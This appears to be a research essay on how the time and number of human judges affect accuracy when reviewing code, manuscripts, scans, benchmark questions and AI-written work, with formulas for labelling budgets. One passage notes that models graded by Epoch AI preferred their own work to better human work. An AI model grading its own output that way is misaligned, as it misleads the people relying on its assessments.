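Code review speed is usually measured in lines read per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record their time and mistakes and review their own designs and code. The researchers measured how quickly developers reviewed their work and what share of the design and code defects they removed.

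Reading speed made a significant difference even after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability and other features of the process. Developers who read at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews. The developers chose their own pace, so the effect of speed is less certain than if their times had been assigned.

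Two hundred lines an hour is 18 seconds per line, which is slow for reading but not for working out what a line does when the input is empty or a file is missing. If the exponential detection law holds, a reviewer who finds half of the defects at this speed would find about 29% at 400 lines an hour and 75% at 100. The 75% is probably too high for people checking their own work, because a developer who misunderstood what the program should do will often reread the mistake with the same misunderstanding.

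Later data from the same training method are similar. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that developers found 53% of design defects in their design reviews. It still recommends that every developer review their own work before testing, because doing so improves quality without increasing the total cost.

The maker of Code Collaborator, a code review tool, reached broadly similar conclusions from 2,500 reviews by professional developers. Its researchers read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted every change to the code that would not have happened without the review. According to a summary on the blog mikeconley.ca, reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per 1,000 lines than average in 87% of cases. Based on the company's findings, an article on the software site CMCrossroads recommends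 reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once and reading fewer than 500 an hour.

The number of defects found per hour was fairly steady before dropping off after about an hour, according to mikeconley.ca. The steady rate explains much of why faster reviewers find fewer defects per line. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour at any speed will find 50 per 1,000 lines when reading 300 lines an hour, but only 25 when reading 600. It also suggests that reviewers usually stop long before they run out of defects to find, so more time per line should help. The drop after an hour is more likely to come from tiredness than from a shortage of defects. If so, a break would help more than continuing.

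The company's count is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it treats every change, even an unnecessary one, as a defect, so false alarms can raise the score. It also omits the defects that reviewers missed. The company sells a review tool, so it has an interest in showing that careful review works.

People wrote the code in all of these studies. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour, an AI-written change of 10,000 lines would take 50 hours to read, and the nine minutes that Wen and colleagues' judges spent on each AI-written program would cover only 30 lines. A developer reviewing AI-written code also has no memory of writing it, so the shares that Kemerer and Paulk found may be too high for such reviews. But the developer also won't automatically share the misunderstanding behind a mistake.

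### Hours spent on a manuscript

Journals ask outside researchers to review manuscripts before publication, usually without pay and at their own pace. Black and colleagues (1998), in the medical journal *JAMA*, found that reviews improved with time spent up to about three hours, but not beyond. Editors and the manuscripts' authors scored the reviews on points such as whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, assessed the methods and supported their comments.

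A review can score well on this scale and still miss an error in the paper's main calculation. The reviewers also chose how long to spend, so the levelling off at three hours may partly reflect slower reviewers and more confusing papers.

In *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, Evans, McNutt and colleagues (1993) approached 226 reviewers about 131 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, and 201 completed a review. Time spent on a review predicted its quality, but not after Evans and colleagues accounted for other characteristics of the reviewers. Part of the apparent benefit of time may therefore come from better reviewers choosing to spend longer, in which case asking a weak reviewer to spend another hour might improve the review little.

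Planted errors give a more direct measure of accuracy. Editors at the *British Medical Journal* inserted eight errors into a 600-word study and sent it to about 300 reviewers. Half found no more than two, and a fifth found none, according to Smith, quoted in Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles* (2023). Further tests, some with very serious errors, had similar results.

Reading 600 words takes under three minutes, so even a busy reviewer could have read the text several times. Some reviewers probably stopped early. Others must have read a sentence with an error and seen nothing wrong. A list of specific things to check would probably help these reviewers more than extra time.

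A simpler problem is that some checks are never made. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Looking up a reference usually takes a minute or two and requires little expertise, but a reviewer given an extra hour for general reading might still not do it. Similarly, Lijo's AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up but often looked up none.

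AI is also writing a growing share of peer reviews. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, were entirely AI-generated, according to Naito. The older findings about hours spent reviewing apply only to reviews done by people.

### Seconds and minutes with a scan

Radiologists can recognise some abnormalities almost at once. In *Lung lesions*, four observers viewed chest X-rays for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or with no time limit. The X-rays came from 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. To keep response bias out of the comparison, the researchers compared how many cancers the observers would detect at each viewing time with a false-positive rate of 20%.

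| | Detected in a quarter of a second | Detected with unlimited time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cancers | 70% | 98% | 1.37 → 2.90 |
| Subtle cancers | 30% | 74% | 0.32 → 1.49 |

The d′ values, calculated from the percentages, show that discrimination improved greatly with more viewing time for both kinds of cancer. In a quarter of a second, observers detected most of the obvious cancers but did only slightly better than chance on the subtle ones. Even with unlimited time, they missed 26% of the subtle cancers. Results for AI-generated images follow a similar pattern.

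The benefit of a longer search is less clear once radiologists have had time to look over the whole image. Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2002), in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, tracked the eyes of three experienced mammographers and six trainees. Each of the 40 cases showed two views of one breast, and 20 contained a suspicious lesion. The mammographers detected 71% of the real lesions within 25 seconds, while the trainees detected 46% within 40 seconds. Searching longer revealed few new lesions and increased the risk of error.

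Expertise appears to affect what a longer search produces. *How experience and training influence mammography expertise* found that false alarms reduced accuracy more over the course of a reading when readers were less expert. The paper attributes trainees' weaker results mainly to a lack of practice in telling malignant lesions from benign ones and from normal variation. A trainee who keeps looking will find more suspicious spots without being better able to judge them. The paper recommends training with feedback from a mentor.

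Nine readers is a small group, and they decided for themselves when to stop. *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy of Screening Mammography* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2012) analysed 11,484 readings by 119 radiologists. The typical reading took about a minute and a half. The study excluded readings of more than five minutes, since the radiologist might have walked away.

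Each extra minute was associated with a 12% rise in the chance that radiologists would recall a woman with cancer for further tests. For a woman without cancer, the rise ranged from 20% when radiologists were unsure of their assessment to 42% when they were very confident.

Carney and colleagues conclude that longer readings slightly improve detection but produce many more false alarms. Suppose a radiologist recalls 70% of women with cancer and 10% of those without it. Relative increases of 12% and 40% would raise these rates to about 78% and 14%, but d′, which measures discrimination, would hardly move, from 1.81 to 1.87. Radiologists who take longer are therefore more ready to recall women, but about as good at telling those with cancer from those without it.

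That tradeoff can still be poor in screening, where few women have cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 do, the same change would find less than half an extra cancer per 1,000 women and cause about 40 more false alarms. But we can't tell from this record whether the extra minute caused the recalls. Radiologists spend longer on images that worry them, and the median reading time was longer for women who were recalled, whether or not they had cancer. Carney and colleagues suggest asking a colleague for a second opinion on difficult cases, which could reduce false alarms without reducing detections.

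In a small experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

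Radiologists who naturally work fast may not lose as much accuracy as those told to speed up. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which reporting speed seemed to play less of a role in errors than other human and technical factors. Fast readers may be more skilled, whereas a reader told to double their speed has to leave something out. Muroff and Berlin, in comments reported in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, warn that much of the research on speed covers few radiologists and few scans. They argue that such work can be a reasonable pilot but is a poor basis for rules that apply to every practice.

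### Why late time adds false alarms in some jobs

The four professions differ in where extra time stops helping and in what reviewers do with it.

| Work | Range of times | Where the gains shrink | What later time adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | About 10 to 20 hours for simple inventions, 23 to 45 for complex ones | They seem to shrink within the range but do not stop | Mostly rejections of weak applications |
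| Code | Speeds above and below 200 to 500 lines an hour | After about an hour in one sitting; no clear limit on time per line | More defects, with false alarms uncounted |
| Manuscripts | Hours, at the reviewer's choice | About three hours | Unclear, because the scores don't measure accuracy |
| Mammograms | Seconds to five minutes, at the reader's choice | About 25 seconds for experienced readers | Few new lesions and more false alarms |

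Part of the difference comes from how much material there is to search. A mammographer can look over an entire image in a few seconds, while a patent examiner has an almost endless number of earlier documents to search. How much is left to search is therefore a better guide to whether another hour would help than how difficult the job is.

The rules for rejecting something also affect the number of false alarms. An examiner who suspects that an invention is obvious has to find documents that show it, and the applicant can dispute them. A code reviewer can often run the program to confirm a suspected defect. These checks filter out many false alarms before they lead to a rejection. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has no such test, and since missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall, a doubtful spot is enough reason to call the woman back.

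People who judge AI outputs could work under either kind of rule. A developer might require judges to back every rejection with a failed test, a contradicting passage or a corrected calculation. Judges given a long time to check would then be less likely to record faults that don't exist. But a judge who rightly suspects an error and can't prove it in time would have to accept the output, just as a hurried patent examiner has to grant the patent.

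## Expert judging that takes hours or days

Developers now ask experts to judge AI-written reports, research code and proofs, and one verdict can take from an hour to several days. Such a verdict is usually taken as correct, so nobody finds out how often it is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, is an exception because experts reviewed its questions quickly and other experts later checked them much more thoroughly.

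### The five-minute rule

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects. The specialists submitted each question with an answer and a rationale explaining why the answer was right. Other experts reviewed the submissions. Their instructions suggested spending three to five minutes on each question and did not require them to check a rationale fully if this would take more than about five minutes.

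The rule saved a lot of work. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a smaller reasoning test, 17 experts spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking questions. They kept 449, which is about two hours of work per question kept. At that rate, 2,500 questions would take more than 5,000 hours, compared with about 200 hours for one five-minute review of each.

A reviewer can usually tell in five minutes whether a question is clear and has a definite answer. Checking the official answer may require a new derivation or a literature search. To catch errors the reviewers missed, the organisers offered a bounty for error reports and had students audit a sample of the questions.

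The organisers' selection method made wrong official answers more common. They accepted only questions that leading AI models failed, and a model is nearly always marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and the models can solve 80% of the other 900, the filter removes 720 sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. About 100 of the remaining 280, or 36%, then have wrong answers. Reviewers who expected one error in ten would have checked far too briefly, like the workers in Lijo's model who trust an AI too much.

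### What the longer checks found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that combined human review with AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

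The maintainers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revised version of their paper. They estimated that experts disagreed with the official answers to 15.4% of questions across the whole test and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from the rule for combining experts' verdicts. A single dissenter may have found a real error or made one, and extra reviewers help to tell which. The maintainers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the test that they would update as people reported problems.

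In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. When a faulty question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

| Check | Questions covered | Result |
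|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues, main figure | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues, main figure | Whole test | 15.4% disputed |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole test | 27% sound as released, 46% revised, 28% still uncertain |

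The three-quarters in the last row includes questions whose official answers were correct, because some of the 1,143 revised questions needed changes only to the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on text-only questions with a corrected statement or answer, and by roughly 8 to 12 points on all text-only questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty statement or answer, which is close to the figures from FutureHouse and from the maintainers' one-dissenter rule.

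Many of the faults were in material that the five-minute rule let reviewers leave unchecked. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage, Zhai and colleagues judged more than 92% of the question statements valid, but 38% of the answers and 66% of the rationales were wrong.

One faulty question concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the draft's words if both were the same model. The official answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently in different calculations. The corrected answer is 100%, because the two models assign identical probabilities in theory. The official explanation is easy to accept on a quick reading because chips do round this way. However, it treats a hardware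 effect as a property of the method. Whether that is an error depends on the question's intended meaning.

Higher scores after the corrections are only weak evidence that the corrections are right, because Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers to find suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest corrections. If experts favoured an answer because several models shared it, the models' scores would rise even when the original answer was correct.

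### A second look by physicists

Zhai and colleagues left many physics questions unresolved. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers in the relevant subfields review 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

The physicists attributed only eight of the 98 failures to the model. In four cases the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its official answer was faulty. Those 86 make up 43% of the 202 physics questions in the study, a higher share than in any of the biology and chemistry checks.

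After the physicists removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise follows from the removal itself. If the model had scored zero on all 86 faulty questions, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82%. Because the higher score depends on the physicists' verdicts, it isn't independent evidence that they were right. Two reviewers agreed on 71% of the 196 questions they both examined, so a different team might have removed a somewhat different set.

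The audit also covered five other physics tests. Across all six, the physicists attributed 19 of 308 apparent failures to the model, 95 to the grader and 194 to the test itself. Many of the grader's mistakes were trivial. On one question about the tension in a rope, a rule-based grader gave no credit for an answer algebraically identical to the official one, though a physicist can see in seconds that the two are equal.

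Other faults become visible only when someone works out the answer. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places without stating which of two common conventions to use for the strength of its magnets, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses the same convention could read the question many times without noticing the omission, but two specialists who calculated the energy separately might find it at once.

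On two tests, the physicists audited questions regardless of the model's answer, but on the other four they looked for errors only in questions the model had been marked wrong on. If a model matched a wrong official answer on one of those four tests, it would have received credit and nobody would have rechecked the question. Such matches are probably rare, but they would make the corrected scores slightly too high.

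### Reports with no answer key

Business reports and slide decks rarely have a single right answer, so two experts may disagree even if neither has missed anything. In Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval study, experts took over an hour on average to make each blind comparison between an AI's work and a professional's. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting cases where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner as half an agreement. They agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As AI work improves, experts may therefore agree less often even if they take as long as before.

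The researchers had each model attempt 220 tasks three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, those comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work and cost more than $90,000 at the occupations' median wages.

The 109-minute average review time is for an expert's first look at a task, which probably includes reading the request and its reference files. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes. If someone reviews the AI's work and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

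M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the AI takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs to do the task, and w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough. When M is small, using the AI saves time only if w is greater than R/H, which is about 27%. The researchers counted the AI's work as good enough when experts preferred it to the professional's. GPT-4o's work was good enough 12.5% of the time, so using it with review made the expert slower. GPT-5's was good enough 39% of the time. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the expert, but after review and repairs the process was only 1.12 times faster.

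These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would save more. But if every output still takes 109 minutes to review, even a perfect AI would make the process only 3.7 times faster. The formula also assumes that reviewers never accept bad work or reject good work. Experts agree with each other about 71% of the time, so reviewers clearly make at least one of these mistakes sometimes.

Other experts re-rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of the new ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's. In about 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic (roughly 3% were catastrophic), and in most of the rest, acceptable but weaker. About 71% of the new ratings were therefore for usable work. The second group did not necessarily take longer, so the changed verdicts show ordinary disagreement between experts more than any effect of time. Nobody re-rated GPT-5's wins, so the exercise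 could reveal only judging mistakes that had counted against GPT-5.

More time might not settle many of these disagreements. Experts judged style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and two people with different tastes can disagree no matter how long they look. But if one of them missed a wrong total in a spreadsheet, a longer check could lead them to agree. Separate scores for correctness and presentation would help show which kind of disagreement is more common.

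Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

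Hand grading therefore revealed a difference that did not show up in the index, though the cause could be the different tasks rather than closer inspection. Epoch's graders saw models settle for their first attempt and fail to pick out the most important findings. To notice the second fault, a grader has to know what the findings should have been, which may mean redoing much of the analysis. The models also preferred their own work to better human work, so they would have been poor substitutes for the graders.

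### Splitting a long judgement into short ones

Research code can take even longer to grade. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent had to write the code, and the researchers then ran it on a fresh computer. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. At the code-review speed of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 8,000 lines in 40 hours.

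To make grading more consistent, the researchers wrote a rubric for each paper with the help of one of its authors. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides this into smaller requirements. The smallest ones are pass-or-fail items of three kinds:

- **Code:** the agent has written what appears to be a correct implementation of some part of the method.
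- **Execution:** a particular experiment has run.
- **Results:** the output matches a particular finding in the paper.

A grader marks only these smallest items. Each larger requirement's score is the average of the scores below it, weighted by importance.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, or about 416 per paper. The researchers kept dividing requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per item, grading one attempt would take 104 hours. A grader who finishes in 40 hours averages just under six minutes per item.

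Grading a PaperBench attempt consists of hundreds of judgements, each taking about five minutes, as long as a review of a Humanity's Last Exam question. The rubric makes these judgements easier by specifying exactly what to look for. It also reduces the risk that a grader will spend all day on one bug and never check whether half of the experiments ran. But each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, so the method saves effort only when many attempts share the same rubric, and an expert reviewing one unusual piece of code is unlikely to have one.

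Dividing the work into many items also doesn't guarantee that mistakes will cancel out. Suppose an agent meets 21% of equally weighted requirements, the average score of the best agent in the original tests. If a grader wrongly marks 10% of the items that should pass and 10% of those that should fail, the agent loses 2.1 points for work it did and gains 7.9 for work it didn't do, so its measured score is about 27%. Adding more items would make that score vary less but wouldn't bring it closer to 21%. A grader who misunderstands a central part of the code may also mark dozens of related items wrongly.

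Because human grading was so slow, Starace and colleagues built an AI judge and compared its marks with those of human experts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the experts' passes it found with the share of its own passes that matched theirs, was 0.83 out of 1. The judge cost about $66 per attempt. The comparison treated the experts' marks as correct, so it can't show where the experts were wrong.

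The researchers also tried a shorter check of the code alone, without running it. This cut the cost of AI grading by about 85%, but the scores were only weakly related to the full check's (a correlation of 0.48 for one model). Code that looks right may crash, or run and give the wrong result. A grader may learn more by running the program and comparing its output with the paper than by reading for another few hours.

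### Proofs that a computer can check

For some mathematical proofs, a computer can now do most of the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean existed the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26.

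One false step can ruin a long proof, so a mathematician who checks it by hand has to follow every step. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the argument sounds. If the proof passes, mathematicians can be confident that the formal theorem is true without reading the proof line by line.

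They must still check that the formal theorem says what they meant. Lean's conventions can mislead an inexperienced reader. For non-negative whole numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The kernel would also accept a proof of a statement that covered only some of the cases in the 1991 conjecture.

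The human work therefore depends mainly on the length of the statement and its definitions, which may fill a few pages when the proof fills hundreds. Definitions from a shared library that many mathematicians already use need less scrutiny than new ones. Rereading a definition may not reveal a fault in it. People are more likely to notice that it doesn't mean what was intended if they test it on simple examples with known answers, or ask a second mathematician to write the statement independently.

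Mathematicians also make mistakes in their own problems. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote questions meant to be hard for AI models and had to write out a solution to each one. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the question's construction and led to a corrected answer. Contributors found more errors, some of them major, when they discussed one another's questions and the models' answers. An AI review then checked for typing errors, missing content and faulty reasoning, and the authors rechecked questions that no model had solved. Unlike rereading alone, the later checks gave people something new to compare with their first answer.

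Even a machine-checked proof may take people a long time to understand. Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), for example, is a written account of a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle. Such an account helps mathematicians see why a result is true and whether its method could solve other problems. Mathematicians rarely record how many hours they spend checking and understanding AI proofs, so there is no time–accuracy curve for either task.

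### One hour against ten

Almost no study has experts grade the same long output for one hour and then for ten. The Humanity's Last Exam audits compare a quick review with a slower one of the same questions, but the slower reviewers were different people, had different instructions, and often had AI help. The second review of GPT-5's losses used different experts and asked them a different question. PaperBench reports how long full grading takes but not how accurate an expert would be after a tenth of that time.

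The exponential detection law predicts poorly over such a wide range. It implies that an expert who finds half of the errors in one hour would find 99.9% of them in ten. But Zhai and colleagues could not settle 28% of the questions after several rounds of review, often because the question lacked an assumption or required an expert with different knowledge. Experts judging long reports are likely to meet both problems.

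An experiment on judging time would need a gold label that doesn't depend on another expert's long review. Researchers could plant five errors in each of 50 sound reports and have two randomly assigned experts check each report, one for an hour and the other for ten. At the GDPval experts' median wages, the 550 hours of grading would cost about $26,000. With 250 planted errors, a rise in detection from 50% to 65% would be clearly larger than chance variation, unless most of the difference came from a few reports or experts. The researchers would also have to count false alarms by asking other experts to check every reported fault that wasn't planted.

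## How to spend a labelling budget: more time, more raters or more items

A developer with 550 hours of expert time can get ten-hour judgements of 55 outputs, ten-minute judgements of 3,300 outputs, or ten separate ten-minute judgements of each of 330 outputs. The best choice depends on what the labels are for and whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

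An independent error is a mistake that differs from judge to judge, such as a misread digit. A shared error is one that most judges make on the same item, perhaps because the output is misleading or because they didn't have time to find the evidence against it.

If each judge has a 70% chance of being right about an item, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a vote of eleven 92%. If each judge has only a 30% chance, those votes are right 22% and 8% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority's answer more predictable, whether or not it is correct.

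Most sets of items contain some that most raters judge correctly and some that most raters get wrong. In the image experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99% for generated images and from 28% to 92% for real photographs. A majority vote among many raters would get the images at the bottom of both ranges wrong.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers is correct. The judges are right with probability p, whether the answer in front of them is correct or wrong. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judges will on average approve

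share approved = pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)θ

A developer who knows p can solve this for θ:

θ = (share approved − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This is a simple case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to AI judges, and the algebra is the same for human judges.

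Dividing by 2p − 1 removes the bias but increases the variance. If half the answers are correct, the share approved in n independent labels has a variance of 1/(4n), whatever p is. The corrected estimate has a variance of 1/(4n(2p − 1)²), so n labels give the same precision as n(2p − 1)² perfect ones.

| Judges' accuracy | Value of one label | Labels needed to match 100 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
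| 55% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 625 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 278 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 123 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% makes each label four times as valuable, so a little more judging time can be well worth spending when judges are barely better than chance. Labels are worth less when correct and incorrect answers are unevenly split. If 90% of the answers are correct, a label from an 80% accurate judge is worth 0.17 of a perfect one, compared with 0.36 if half are correct.

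The correction also depends on knowing p, the judges' accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct and the developer overestimates the judges' accuracy by five points. The corrected estimate is 77% if the judges are 90% accurate, but 65% if they are 55% accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates from AI judges also degrade sharply as the judge gets worse.

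Correction can put two models in the wrong order if one of them makes more convincing mistakes. Suppose judges approve 90% of both models' correct answers, but 20% of model A's wrong answers and 50% of model B's. If A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, judges approve 69% of A's answers and 74% of B's. Correcting both scores with the average error rates still puts B ahead, by 71% to 62%. More labels would make the developer more confident in this wrong ranking.

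### The best time per item

Longer judgements are worth more each, but a budget buys fewer of them. To see where the balance lies, suppose accuracy rises from chance towards a ceiling a:

p(t) = ½ + (a − ½)(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the judging time and τ (tau) sets how slowly accuracy rises. If every item also has an overhead of h, the value of the labels per unit of time is

(2a − 1)²(1 − e^(−t/τ))² / (t + h)

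This is highest when e^(t/τ) = 1 + 2(t + h)/τ, which has to be solved numerically.

| Overhead per item | Best judging time | Share of the possible accuracy gain reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26τ | 72% |
| τ | 1.92τ | 85% |
| 4τ | 2.66τ | 93% |
| 10τ | 3.32τ | 96% |

With no overhead, judges should stop well before their accuracy levels off. The accuracy ceiling doesn't affect the best judging time, so judges who can reach 95% and judges who can reach only 65% should take equally long if τ is the same, although the first group's labels are worth nine times as much.

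Judging time only needs to be roughly right. With no overhead, spending half or twice the best time loses 15% to 18% of the information. Time spent reading a source counts as overhead, so if τ is five minutes and the source takes 20 minutes to read, the best judging time is about another 13 minutes on the output.

These figures are an illustration, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The aim is to estimate a rate across many items, half of which are correct.
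- Judges are equally accurate on correct and wrong items, and the developer knows how accurate they are.
- Errors on different items are independent.
- Items are plentiful, and each gets one label.
- Judges use all their time, and their accuracy follows the curve above.

They don't apply to a worker checking a single draft before sending it out, who can't average away a missed error.

The accuracies that Kamali and colleagues measured on generated images can replace the invented curve. The table shows how many perfect labels an hour of judging would be equivalent to, assuming that raters are equally accurate on real photographs. The overheads are also assumed.

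| Display time | Accuracy | Value of one label | Per hour, no overhead | Per hour, 10 seconds' overhead | Per hour, 30 seconds' overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 0.19 | 697 | 63 | 22 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 0.29 | 210 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.36 | 130 | 65 | 32 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 0.41 | 74 | 49 | 29 |

With 10 seconds of overhead for loading the image and recording the answer, five seconds of viewing gives the most information per second. With no overhead, one second is best by a wide margin. Accuracy on real photographs stopped rising at about 77%. Accounting for this plateau lowers the 10-second and 20-second figures in the middle column to 58 and 42, which strengthens the case for five seconds.

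### What a majority vote can't fix

Five seconds of viewing per image is a good choice for estimating what share of a large collection is fake. When each image gets only one label, it doesn't matter whether other judges would have made the same mistake, as long as the developer knows how often judges go wrong. Shared errors matter when every image needs the right label, and the same study's results then support longer viewing.

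Viewers did no better than chance on 43% of the generated images after one second and on 17% after twenty seconds. If most viewers were wrong about all of those images, a majority vote would miss the same shares of fakes, however many people voted. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because accuracy on some of those images may have been at or just above 50%.

The QuALITY reading questions show the same problem. On half of them, most hurried readers answered wrongly, and fifty people skimming for the same keywords would mostly miss the same passages. A vote of three people who had read the whole story was right on 89% of that half.

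Even when all errors are independent, it can be better to increase the time per item before adding raters. On the curve above with a ceiling of 90%, one rater who spends 3τ on an item is right 88% of the time, while a majority vote of three raters who spend τ each is right 85% of the time. With a total of 9τ, three raters who spend 3τ each reach 96%, while a single rater reaches only 90%. A developer should therefore add time while the curve is steep and add raters once it has flattened. Overhead favours a single rater, since each extra rater repeats it.

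More time does little to help judges who lack the necessary knowledge, like the non-experts who answered GPQA questions. Taking a vote can make the result worse if only a few judges have that knowledge. If one judge in ten knows that regulators have withdrawn a drug, the other nine will outvote that judge, so it helps to ask judges for evidence as well as a verdict.

| Why judges go wrong | More raters | More time | What else helps |
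|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses of attention | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Breaks, clear instructions |
| Not enough time to reach the evidence | Helps little | Helps a lot | Pointing judges to the relevant passage |
| Missing knowledge | Helps little unless judges can share it | Helps little unless they can look it up | Experts |
| No way to test a convincing claim | Helps little | Helps little | Running code, looking up references, outputs that are easier to check |

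### More raters or more items

Many benchmark designers collect several labels per item and keep the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with two categories and a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better of two classifiers (models that sort items into categories). They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception for smaller budgets.

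The value formula shows roughly why. If judges are right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time. Using three judges triples the labelling cost of an item but multiplies the value of its label by only 1.74, from 0.36 to 0.63. That multiplier can never exceed 2.25, however accurate the judges are.

The theorem assumes that new items cost almost nothing. With 80% accurate judges, collecting three votes per item becomes worthwhile when producing an item costs about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for developers who need a precise accuracy figure instead of a ranking, and for label errors that favour the worse model. Errors shared between judges don't generally make a majority vote worthwhile. If judges are always right about some items and always wrong about the rest, repeat labels add nothing.

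*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the same advice with human ratings. Rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

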